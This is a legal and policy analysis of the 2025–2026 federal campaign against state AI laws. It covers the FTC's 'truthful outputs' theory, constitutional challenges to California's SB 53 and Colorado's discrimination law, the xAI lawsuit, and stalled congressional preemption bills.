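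Kevin Moriarty, a former FTC adviser, concludes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) that the FTC can rely only on the argument that state laws are an obstacle to Congress's aims. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called that kind of preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. The FTC's proposal is cautious, saying that federal law preempts a state law "to the extent it conflicts" with a federal scheme, which is true of any state law.

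The phrase "truthful outputs" also implies that a tool is more truthful before anyone adjusts it. Whether that is true depends on the tool, and someone has to test it to find out. If the tool learned from an employer that had unfairly favored men, its rankings would partly predict the employer's favoritism, and an adjustment might make them better predictions of job performance. With a different tool, the adjustment might make the predictions worse.

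The objection to Colorado's new law is also too broad. Federal employment law puts similar pressure on employers and the companies that sell them hiring software, so by the same reasoning Congress would have been requiring deception for decades.

An agency uses a policy statement to explain how it reads the law, but the statement doesn't bind courts or states. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, argued that the administration issued the order expecting states to back down anyway. It quoted Ferguson's own warning that agencies go too far when they announce "de facto rules" through a supposedly nonbinding statement.

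The proposal might even leave AI companies with more regulation. Moriarty points out that its reasoning would apply to many other things users reasonably expect, such as a chatbot recommending products in their interest and not an advertiser's. Arnold & Porter warns that businesses that fine-tune somebody else's model could also face enforcement. The International Center for Law & Economics, a free-market research institute, complains that the FTC gives little practical guidance on what would count as a violation. Companies could therefore face an uncertain new federal risk as well as the state laws, at least until a court rules on preemption.

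### Why the theory hardly fits a safety law

SB 53 doesn't require a model to give any particular answer. It requires developers to publish more about how they manage their models, which makes them less likely to violate section 5 of the FTC Act by misleading customers. SB 53 also penalizes materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so state and federal law support each other on this point.

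The FTC could argue that a safety plan changes a model's outputs indirectly, since a developer might train a model to refuse questions about making a biological weapon in order to follow its plan. But a refusal doesn't mislead the user as a secretly altered ranking does, and SB 53 requires the developer to publish the plan. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC also doesn't object to companies blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks.

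Arnold & Porter also thinks that state laws on transparency and risk management are arguably compatible with truthful disclosure to users. The order's other complaints, about compelled speech and interstate commerce, would give the administration better grounds for challenging SB 53.

### The recommendation to Congress

The White House published its recommendation for a federal law in March 2026. Axios describes the four-page document as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. Congress hasn't passed a law based on it.

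Under Order 14365, the White House's recommendation may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on how state governments buy and use AI. The order allows for more exemptions but doesn't include one for catastrophic risk.

These exemptions apply only to the proposed legislation. They don't stop the AI Litigation Task Force from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from calling one onerous, although attacking a law that protects children would be politically awkward for the administration.

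### How states have responded

States have mostly kept regulating AI. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump signed the order, and Illinois added its own safety law in July. Six months after the order, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that states were increasingly regulating chatbots used by children, AI in the workplace and the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe. By then, legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, cited in *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (The News International, 2026). On December 1, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, released a survey of the year's state AI regulation. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) describes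 interest from both parties.

Connecticut still passed a law in 2026 on discrimination, the area the order criticizes most. Under the law, an employer can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying that it used automated software. But if the employer had tested the software for bias, a court may take that into account. This gives employers a reason to look for bias without requiring them to produce equal outcomes.

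Other states have retreated from AI regulation, but they did so before the December 2025 order and for their own reasons. According to Arnold & Porter, Utah narrowed its AI law in 2025, and Texas required proof of intent for discrimination claims the same year. Virginia's governor vetoed a broad AI bill in March 2025, calling it "burdensome" to the industry. Levy writes that governors had blocked earlier, wider bills because they thought the bills were too hard on the industry, and that legislators then returned with narrower ones.

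Colorado is the administration's best example of success, but the order was only one of several pressures on the state. The governor called a special session in August 2025 to address industry complaints about the state's AI law, and the legislature delayed it. He then brought together businesses, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement. Trump signed his order during those negotiations, and xAI and the Justice Department challenged the law in court the following April. Federal pressure may have sped up the replacement or weakened it, but Colorado was already trying to replace the law before Trump signed the order.

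Direct lobbying may have worked better than the order's formal tools, at least with Republican legislators. Axios reported in April that the White House was calling legislators in Republican states to seek changes to AI bills it disliked. In Utah, it opposed a Republican's bill that would have made frontier developers publish safety and child-protection plans, and the bill didn't become law. Lobbying can stop a bill before it passes, when the federal government generally can't yet challenge it in court. Lobbying is much less useful in California, New York and Illinois, where Democrats control the government.

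Virginia's legislature put off most of its AI bills until 2027. The order's main effect on states that haven't decided how to regulate AI might be to encourage them to wait for Congress or the courts. But the FTC has given states that have already passed AI laws less reason to compromise. Within two months of Colorado replacing its law with a weaker one, the FTC suggested that federal law might override the new law too.

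## Can state AI laws be struck down without an act of Congress?

A federal court can strike down a state AI law without a new act of Congress, but only if the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. No court appears to have done this to a state safety law. The most promising argument against California's SB 53 is that the law compels companies to publish opinions, but that argument could invalidate only part of the law. The Justice Department made an equal protection argument against Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, but Colorado replaced the law before any judge ruled on the argument.

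The table ranks the theories from strongest to weakest against a safety law like SB 53. It leaves out grant conditions, which can pressure a state but can't invalidate its law.

| Theory | Against SB 53 | Against Colorado's 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compelled speech | Serious against published risk assessments, weak against plain facts | Uncertain, because courts haven't settled whether software's output is speech |
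| 2. Burden on interstate commerce | Weak | Weak |
| 3. Conflict with existing federal law | Very weak | Very weak |
| 4. A disclosure standard from the FCC | Very weak, because the FCC probably lacks the power | Very weak |
| 5. The FTC's theory of "truthful outputs" | Almost none | Weak |
| 6. Equal protection | None | Serious against one exemption, weaker against the rest |

### Compelled speech

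A state's power to make companies disclose information depends on what they must disclose. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld an Ohio rule that lawyers who advertised no fee for losing clients also had to say that those clients might still owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state can generally require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own services, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome.

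Outside that category, a state law is harder to defend. Under strict scrutiny, the toughest test, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech no more than necessary, which states usually fail to do.

The Supreme Court narrowed *Zauderer* in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court held 5–4 that the notice probably violated the First Amendment, because it was about the state's services rather than the centers' own and because abortion is a controversial subject. But the majority said it was not questioning health and safety warnings that courts had long accepted.

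Since then the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has ruled against two of the state's disclosure laws:

- In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content. The state could demand the reports but would have kept them confidential, so confidentiality alone doesn't save a reporting rule.
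- In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it ruled against a requirement that social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and extremism. The judges thought this made companies take positions on contested political questions.

In November 2025, while an appeal continued, the same court paused a law that makes large companies report their financial risks from climate change, but left in force a law on reporting greenhouse gas emissions. The judges didn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that emissions are measurable facts, while a risk report contains predictions and judgments.

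SB 53 contains both kinds of disclosure. Its incident reports and safety plans look fairly safe under *Zauderer* because they mostly describe a company's own models and conduct. The published risk summaries are the most vulnerable because they require a judgment that experts dispute.

California would have a good defense even of the risk summaries. Both of the 2024 cases concerned companies' opinions about other people's speech, and in *NetChoice* the judges said that requiring a company to measure and report other risks of its service might not be a problem. The risk that a model will help someone make nerve gas is much more like the risk of a faulty product than a dispute about hate speech. If a court applied strict scrutiny anyway, preventing mass deaths would surely count as a compelling interest. The state would have more trouble explaining why the assessments must be public when it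 could read them in confidence. A court might therefore strike down the requirement to publish summaries and leave the confidential reports in place.

Scholars disagree about how suspicious courts should be of disclosure laws. Eric Goldman argues in *The Constitutionality of Mandating Editorial Transparency* (2022) that officials can use them to pressure online platforms over what they publish. Robert Post, by contrast, argues in *Compelled Commercial Speech* (2015) that the Constitution protects commercial speech mainly because it informs the public, so a rule that adds accurate information does little damage. Goldman's concern is serious for social media but less so for a safety plan, because officials gain little control over what anyone reads.

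The right not to speak also belongs to the companies, so it isn't clear that the federal government could sue on their behalf. The leading developers were already publishing safety plans before SB 53, and may not want to tell a court that doing so violates their rights. The most likely challenger is Elon Musk's xAI. It sued California over a separate law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block that law while the case went on.

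### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce, even when Congress has not legislated. This limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, is the basis for the complaint in Order 14365 that states regulate beyond their borders.

A state law that favors local businesses over outsiders is nearly always invalid. SB 53 treats the two alike, giving a developer in San Francisco the same duties as one in Texas. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can still invalidate such a law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona order requiring a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state. The grower would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000,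 although it already had one 31 miles away in California.

The leading modern case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small enclosures. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so the ban mostly affected farmers who could not vote there. All nine justices still refused to hold that a state law is invalid merely because it has large effects elsewhere. The farmers' complaint was much like the one the administration now makes about SB 53.

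In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, takes *Ross* to mean that a state law is generally safe unless it deliberately favors local businesses. He expects the best-known safety laws to survive this kind of challenge, and points out that the justices in *Pike* said they were not dealing with a safety law.

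The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, had argued the opposite in September 2025, saying that bills such as New York's RAISE Act would burden the whole country while probably doing little for safety. Bullock replies that whether a safety law works is a policy question, which judges usually leave to legislators.

Bullock is probably right about the outcome, but *Ross* was closer than his summary suggests. Five justices thought the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. They lost because one of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, thought a judge couldn't weigh a financial cost against the moral value of treating animals well. A company challenging SB 53 could argue that its case is different, because both the damage from accidents and the cost of compliance can be expressed in dollars.

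The company would then have to prove that its costs are large, and existing estimates don't support that claim. A state law that forced developers to change how they train their models would be much easier to attack on this ground than one that made them publish a plan.

In *State Regulation of Online Behavior* (2023), Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh argue that states can often regulate online services without burdening the rest of the country, because a website can tell roughly where its users are and follow different rules in different places. Their argument supports state rules for chatbots, because a company can adjust a chatbot for each state. It supports SB 53 less, because developers sell the same model everywhere, although publishing a plan to satisfy California doesn't stop anyone from selling that model in Texas.

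### Preemption by existing federal law

The Justice Department could also argue that existing federal regulations preempt a state AI law, but hardly any federal rules for AI developers exist.

The administration might answer that the federal government has deliberately chosen to leave developers alone, and that states must respect that choice. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar argument in *Puerto Rico v. Isla Petroleum* (1988). Puerto Rico regulated gasoline prices after Congress let federal controls on oil prices expire, and oil companies argued that Congress had chosen to leave the market free. The Court held that there is no preemption "in vacuo", meaning without a federal statute or a constitutional provision to support it.

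A better argument relies on foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The law was meant to help Holocaust survivors and their families collect on unpaid policies. The president had made agreements with Germany and other governments to settle these claims through a voluntary international process, and the Court held 5–4 that the law interfered with that policy.

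SB 53 resembles the law in *Garamendi* in that California again demands disclosure where the president prefers voluntary cooperation, but *Garamendi* relied on actual agreements with foreign governments about the same claims. A general wish to stay ahead of China is much vaguer. It could also apply to state taxes, electricity rules or minimum wages, since all of them affect the cost of developing AI. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court also refused to let a presidential memorandum override Texas's criminal procedure to enforce a treaty obligation.

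Bullock adds that if a costly state AI law clearly conflicted with federal law, a company could sue without waiting for the Justice Department. In December 2025, he knew of no such suit over the best-known laws. This is only modest evidence that those laws don't clearly conflict with federal law, because a company might put up with a law it dislikes to avoid the bad publicity of fighting a safety rule in court.

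### Equal protection and Colorado's 2024 law

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from denying anyone "the equal protection of the laws". Courts apply strict scrutiny when a state treats people differently by race, and a nearly as demanding test when it treats them differently by sex. The leading recent case on race is *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended most use of race in university admissions. A law that uses no such category usually needs only a rational basis. SB 53 classifies developers by computing power and revenue, so an equal protection challenge to it would almost certainly fail.

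Colorado's 2024 law was more vulnerable to a legal challenge. The Justice Department (2026) made two equal protection claims in its April announcement. One was that the law required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, which can push them to base decisions on race or sex. The other was that the law exempted some discrimination if it was meant to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination".

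The first claim has some support at the Supreme Court. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Court held that the city had illegally discriminated against the successful candidates. In a separate opinion, Justice Antonin Scalia warned that the Court would eventually have to decide whether laws against unintentional discrimination violate equal protection.

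They haven't done so yet. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted claims of unintentional discrimination under federal housing law, although it warned that remedies should not turn into racial quotas. A company can often reduce a gap between groups without using race. If a hiring tool gives applicants lower scores for living far from the office, for instance, and distance doesn't predict job performance, the developer can delete that factor. Colorado required reasonable care, and a change like this would often have met that requirement.

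The objection to the exemption is stronger. Under Colorado's law, a system's legality depended partly on whether it discriminated in favor of diversity. Colorado could have replied that it was only declining to punish such systems, and that other laws against discrimination still applied to them. A court could have avoided the larger question by striking down the exemption and keeping the rest of the law.

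### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

xAI sued Colorado in federal court on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the 2024 law was due to take effect. The company's main complaint was about free speech. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes its claim that the law made developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems".

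This claim goes further than an objection to publishing a report, because it treats the design of an AI model as expression. Legal scholars disagree about that. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that the First Amendment generally protects what AI systems produce, partly because users have a right to receive it. Peter Salib replies in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody communicates a message through a large model's output, so the government should have more room to regulate it for safety. Even if the First Amendment protects a chatbot's essays, a number that ranks a loan applicant looks more like part of a business decision than an essay.

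The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. The law firm Proskauer thought this was the first time since Order 14365 that the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. The department made only the equal protection argument, not xAI's free speech argument. This may be because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join an important private lawsuit about discrimination based on race, sex, religion or national origin, but gives no similar right to join a free speech case.

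Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the deadlines in the case and cancel a hearing. On April 27 Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed and ordered the state not to enforce the law until the court had ruled on a request for a preliminary injunction, which xAI had yet to file. Colorado also can't investigate or punish alleged violations up to 14 days after that ruling, as Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) explains. Because all three parties had asked for the delay, the order isn't evidence of who would have won.

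Colorado replaced the law in May. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, noted that this might make some or all of the claims moot, leaving a court nothing to decide on those claims.

However, a state can't always end a case by rewriting its law. Jacksonville, Florida, replaced a program that favored minority-owned businesses after contractors sued over it. The new program disadvantaged the contractors in much the same way, so in 1993 the Supreme Court let them keep suing. xAI could therefore revise its complaint and argue that the new law has the same faults as the old one.

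That would be difficult, because most of what xAI and the Justice Department objected to is gone. The remaining requirements are largely notices and explanations. For example, a business that turns someone down must explain in plain language what role the software played (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). These are mostly facts about the company's own conduct, which states can generally require companies to disclose under *Zauderer*. xAI could still raise the FTC's complaint about fear of liability.

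*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the lawsuit was still pending in early October and that Colorado was still not enforcing the law. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on whether either version of the law is constitutional. It is also unclear whether Chung's order protects companies under the new law, since he issued it when only the old one existed.

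Meanwhile, Colorado is preparing to enforce the replacement. Its attorney general must adopt detailed rules before the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The office held a hearing on a revised draft on October 26 and said it would initially focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise isn't binding, and asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules come out. The complaint is reasonable, especially because the next attorney general, Jena Griswold, who was elected in November, could set different priorities (Law360, *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*).

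### Has the Justice Department sued over a safety law?

No federal lawsuit against SB 53 or the New York and Illinois safety laws had come to light as of early December 2026. The Justice Department could challenge the New York and Illinois laws before they take effect on January 1, as xAI did with Colorado's law.

SB 53 had seemed an obvious target because a leaked draft of Order 14365 criticized it by name, but the version Trump signed mentioned only Colorado's law. Bullock concluded at the time that federal action against SB 53 had gone from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". A year later, even that estimate looks a little high. The department may also be waiting for a better test case, because a loss against California would make its threats to other states less convincing.

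The department has taken sides in at least one other case. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 it supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudify" technology, which uses AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. A federal judge was then considering whether to block the ban. The department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's opinion, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Filing one is a smaller step than joining the case, as the department did in Colorado.

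The Minnesota case was a surprising choice for an administration that supports a federal law against publishing fake nudes. The positions are compatible, since someone could favor punishing people who publish these images and still think that a ban on the technology goes too far. In both known cases, the department backed a company that had already sued. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues predicted in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department's intervention could encourage challenges to other state AI laws. So far, states with safety laws may have as much to fear from a company willing to sue as from the department.

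### Does the FCC have power over AI models?

The FCC would need authority over AI models from Congress to preempt state laws with a national disclosure standard. The Communications Act gives it authority over telecommunications services, and an AI model isn't one. According to Bullock, the FCC had never before claimed significant authority over AI development.

The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said in 2025 that his agency was looking into whether the Communications Act gives it authority to preempt state AI laws. His best legal basis may be section 253, which lets the FCC preempt state requirements that effectively prohibit a company from offering telecommunications services. Phone companies increasingly use AI to run their networks, so a state ban on that use might qualify. But SB 53 doesn't stop anyone from offering telephone service.

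The FCC has already lost a similar fight. In 2017 it decided that it had little power over broadband providers. It repealed its net neutrality rules, which had required providers to treat all internet traffic equally, and tried to stop states from adopting their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court let the repeal stand but threw out the blanket ban on state rules, because an agency that lacks the power to regulate a subject generally can't forbid states to regulate it. California later enforced its own net neutrality law.

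Recent Supreme Court decisions make the FCC's task even harder. Since 2024, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. They also expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who strongly supports preempting state AI laws, calls trying to do so through the Communications Act "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that usually favors more regulation, largely agrees.

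### Can an FTC policy statement preempt a state law?

The FTC at least has a relevant statute, section 5 of the FTC Act, but its policy statement adds nothing to that statute. The law firm BCLP calls it "curious" that the FTC asked for public comments on what is normally the least binding form of agency guidance.

The Supreme Court considered an agency's opinion about preemption in *Wyeth v. Levine*, a 2009 case about a drug label. The Food and Drug Administration had declared, in the introduction to a regulation, that its approval of a label preempted lawsuits under state law. The justices gave the declaration no weight, partly because the agency had reversed its earlier position without giving the states a chance to comment. The FTC has asked for comments, but its position is also a sudden change, since Bullock could find no earlier case in which the FTC had used the ban on deception to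 preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

To preempt a state law, the FTC would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with section 5 itself. A company could also make this argument in its own defense and cite the policy statement. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC might argue that Colorado's law pressures developers to change their models in ways that are hard to explain fully to customers. That alone probably wouldn't persuade a court, because the FTC Act has no clause overriding state law, and states have enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside it for decades. The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that the FTC can't displace state AI laws that Congress has not overridden.

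The EFF also argues that the statement violates the First Amendment because it would let the FTC judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC would probably respond that it is only targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. That defense works better for hiring software than for a chatbot answering a contested historical question, where officials would first have to decide which answer is accurate. The administration accuses states of compelling speech, yet its own remedy would make companies attach prominent warnings to their products.

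### Can the president add conditions to grants?

Congress can attach conditions to funding to get states to do things it might not be able to order directly. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that withheld 5 percent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court held that such spending must serve the general welfare, and that the conditions must be clear, relate to the purpose of the money, and not require a state to violate the Constitution.

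Financial pressure on states can also become compulsion. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court reviewed a threat to withdraw all of a state's existing Medicaid funding unless it expanded the program. Federal Medicaid money made up more than 10 percent of the average state's budget, and Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head". In *Dole*, South Dakota had stood to lose less than half of 1 percent of its budget.

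California could not easily argue that the threat to its broadband money is that coercive. Its whole allocation under the BEAD program is roughly 0.6 percent of one year's state budget, and Order 14365 threatens only part of it. The argument would be stronger for a small rural state, or if agencies attached the same condition to many grants at once. According to Bullock, the federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it in discretionary grants.

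The states' strongest objection is that Congress never set this condition. In both *Dole* and *NFIB*, the condition was in a statute. For BEAD, Congress wrote a formula for dividing the money and didn't mention AI laws. It considered a condition of this kind in 2025 and left it out, which weakens the president's claim to be carrying out Congress's wishes. The condition is also only weakly connected to broadband. The lower drinking age at issue in *Dole* plausibly leads to more road deaths, but a duty to publish a safety plan for an AI model doesn't make it harder to lay cable.

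States won a similar case. In 2025 the Transportation Department told states that they had to help enforce immigration law to receive its grants. A federal court in Rhode Island ruled that November that the condition was unlawful because the department had no authority from Congress to impose it, had acted arbitrarily, and had violated the constitutional limits on spending.

States would find it harder to win a case about BEAD. The program's statute exempts its decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a state probably couldn't argue that the Commerce Department had acted arbitrarily. In suits under the statute, a court can overturn a funding decision only for something like corruption, fraud or misconduct. Bullock thinks states might get around this by arguing that the department had exceeded its powers altogether, but courts rarely accept that argument. The Supreme Court also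 indicated in two 2025 emergency orders that some disputes over canceled grants belong in a special court for money claims against the government, so a state might first have to argue over which court should hear its case.

Other grants don't have these special protections, but each has its own statute, which may give an agency wide discretion over who gets the money or almost none. A state that lost several grants might need several lawsuits, and could wait years for the money even if it won them all. A legislature deciding whether to pass an AI law has to consider that delay, even if the government's legal case is weak.

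## Why has Congress not set one federal standard?

Congress could settle most of the conflict over state AI laws with a single statute, but repeated attempts since May 2025 have all failed or stalled. Under the bargain being discussed, Congress would override state laws, as the industry and the administration want, and in exchange would put federal duties on developers. The first proposals would have overridden state laws without imposing any duties. By December 2026, the three leading bills on frontier AI contained strong duties but didn't override stronger state laws. Trump would probably veto them.

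| Date | Proposal | What states would lose | What developers would have to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House moratorium | Enforcement of most AI laws for ten years | Nothing | The Senate rewrote it |
| June 2025 | Senate moratorium | The same, but only in states that took certain broadband money | Nothing | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| November 2025 | Pause in the defense bill | Enforcement of state AI laws for a time | Nothing agreed | Negotiators left it out |
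| March 2026 | White House framework | Laws on AI development, among others | Protect children, but nothing on catastrophic risk | Congress passed no law based on it |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Laws on model development, for three years | Publish safety plans, undergo audits, report incidents | The sponsors replaced it |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, first version | New laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure | Much the same as in June | Its Democratic co-author revised it |
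| September 2026 | Senate talks | State AI laws, to an unsettled extent | Design models to prevent catastrophes | No deal |
| December 2026 | FRONTIER (revised), MONITOR and SAFE AI | No stronger laws | Undergo evaluations, with a federal power to block models | Not passed |

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into their budget bill. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have enforced criminal laws, laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treat AI like any other technology. The House passed the budget bill by 215 votes to 214.

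The ban would have covered California's SB 53, then still a bill, and Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, without replacing either with a federal rule.

Republicans put the ban on enforcing state AI laws in a budget reconciliation bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, while most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Byrd rule lets senators object to any part of a reconciliation bill that affects federal money only incidentally, and the ban has little to do with the budget. So in June the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Ted Cruz of Texas, made compliance a condition of federal broadband (BEAD) funding, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explains. A later version tied the ban to $500 million in new money, though Democrats warned that the wording could also endanger money already promised to states.

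The rewrite dealt with the procedural problem but weakened the ban, because a state could now keep its laws by turning down the money. California could easily have given up its share of the $500 million, but poorer states would have found it harder to refuse.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, helped lead the effort to remove the moratorium. Tennessee gives people a property right in their own voices, including AI imitations, and she wanted to protect the state's music industry, according to Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws*. She and Cruz briefly agreed on a five-year version that exempted laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But the deal barred even those laws from putting an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and Blackburn dropped it about a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

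The margin overstates how many senators opposed preemption. Cruz voted for removal once he had clearly lost, and he kept pressing for a moratorium. But the vote showed that Republican leaders couldn't get even a simple majority for a ban that gave nothing in return.

States then continued to pursue their own AI laws. In a July analysis, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, identified bills in California, New York and Michigan as the most significant. All three would require major developers to publish safety protocols, and two have become law. The House version of the moratorium would have blocked enforcement of both until 2035.

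### The defense bill and Cruz's sandbox

Congress passes a defense policy bill every year, and members who dislike one part of it are reluctant to vote down the rest. On November 18, 2025, Trump urged Congress to pass a federal AI standard and suggested putting it in that bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Urges Congress to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). He said state overregulation threatened the investment behind the country's economic growth.

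The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, supported overriding state AI laws, but Republican senators were divided. Josh Hawley of Missouri had called it "crazy" to override states that protected children from online exploitation. Mike Rounds of South Dakota preferred to leave state laws alone at least until there was a national standard, and thought Congress might borrow some of the states' ideas. Democratic senators Edward Markey and Elizabeth Warren wrote to colleagues opposing any moratorium. The compromise bill that negotiators released in early December left the moratorium out.

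Trump responded the next day by promising a "ONE RULE" executive order, saying no company could be expected to get 50 approvals every time it wanted to do something. The state safety laws don't require approvals, but the complaint was popular with the technology industry. NetChoice, an industry group, told Roll Call that differing state rules would be a "compliance nightmare". Order 14365 followed within days, so the executive campaign against state laws began largely because Congress had refused to act.

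Cruz had meanwhile tried another approach. His SANDBOX Act of September 2025 would let companies apply to the White House science office for two-year waivers from federal regulations that hindered an AI product. Companies could renew a waiver for up to ten years in total. Applicants would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers and explain how they would reduce them.

A waiver could be valuable to a company making an AI medical device or a self-driving truck. It would do much less for a frontier developer, because few federal rules govern the training of large models. The bill didn't address state laws, so it couldn't settle the dispute over preemption. It hasn't become law, but the White House adopted the general idea of regulatory sandboxes the following March.

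### What the White House asked for in March 2026

The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026), published on March 20, is the fullest statement of the administration's own terms. It asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", and names three things that states should not do:

- regulate AI development, which the framework calls "inherently interstate" and important to foreign policy and national security;
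- unduly burden people's use of AI for something they could lawfully do without it;
- penalize developers when somebody else breaks the law with their models.

States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. They could also decide where data centers go and how their own agencies and schools use AI.

The ban on regulating development would cover SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, since they regulate how companies manage models during training and testing. The second restriction could affect rules on particular products. Illinois, for example, bars therapists from letting AI treat their clients, although therapists may lawfully treat those clients themselves.

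The framework would preserve general state laws but keep states from regulating AI development, and these two parts would be hard to apply together. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in relies on general laws, but it asks a court to make OpenAI change how it tests unreleased models, which is part of development. Congress would have to specify which part takes priority in such a case.

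The third restriction also fits poorly with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's later promise that AI companies would stay liable for what they build. If a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital, a state might be unable to fine the developer even for leaving out an obvious safeguard. The word "penalize" may still allow victims to sue, but the framework doesn't explicitly permit this.

The White House told Congress not to "create any new federal rulemaking body". It wanted existing agencies to oversee AI in the fields they know, alongside industry-led standards. This makes sense for medical software or lending, but it works less well for frontier models because no existing agency has general authority over how a company trains and tests them. In its framework, the White House also asked Congress to give national security agencies enough technical capacity to understand frontier models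 and plan for any dangers, in consultation with developers, but it didn't propose any duty to test a model or report an accident.

The White House does want new federal rules to protect children. It asked Congress to require age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use, along with features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It also suggested a federal law against unauthorized AI copies of a person's voice or likeness. The administration thus accepts that existing law is not enough for some harms and that companies should sometimes have to act before anyone is hurt, but it objects to imposing such duties on frontier development.

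The framework would have removed the state safety laws without replacing them, so supporters of those laws had no reason to accept the deal.

### The House draft of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, two House members, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, offered a more even trade when they released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats signed on. *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that Trahan gave the effort bipartisan legitimacy but that neither she nor Obernolte held a leadership role on the committee that mattered most.

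The draft would have put duties on large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, states could not have made or enforced laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The duties depended on a developer's size:

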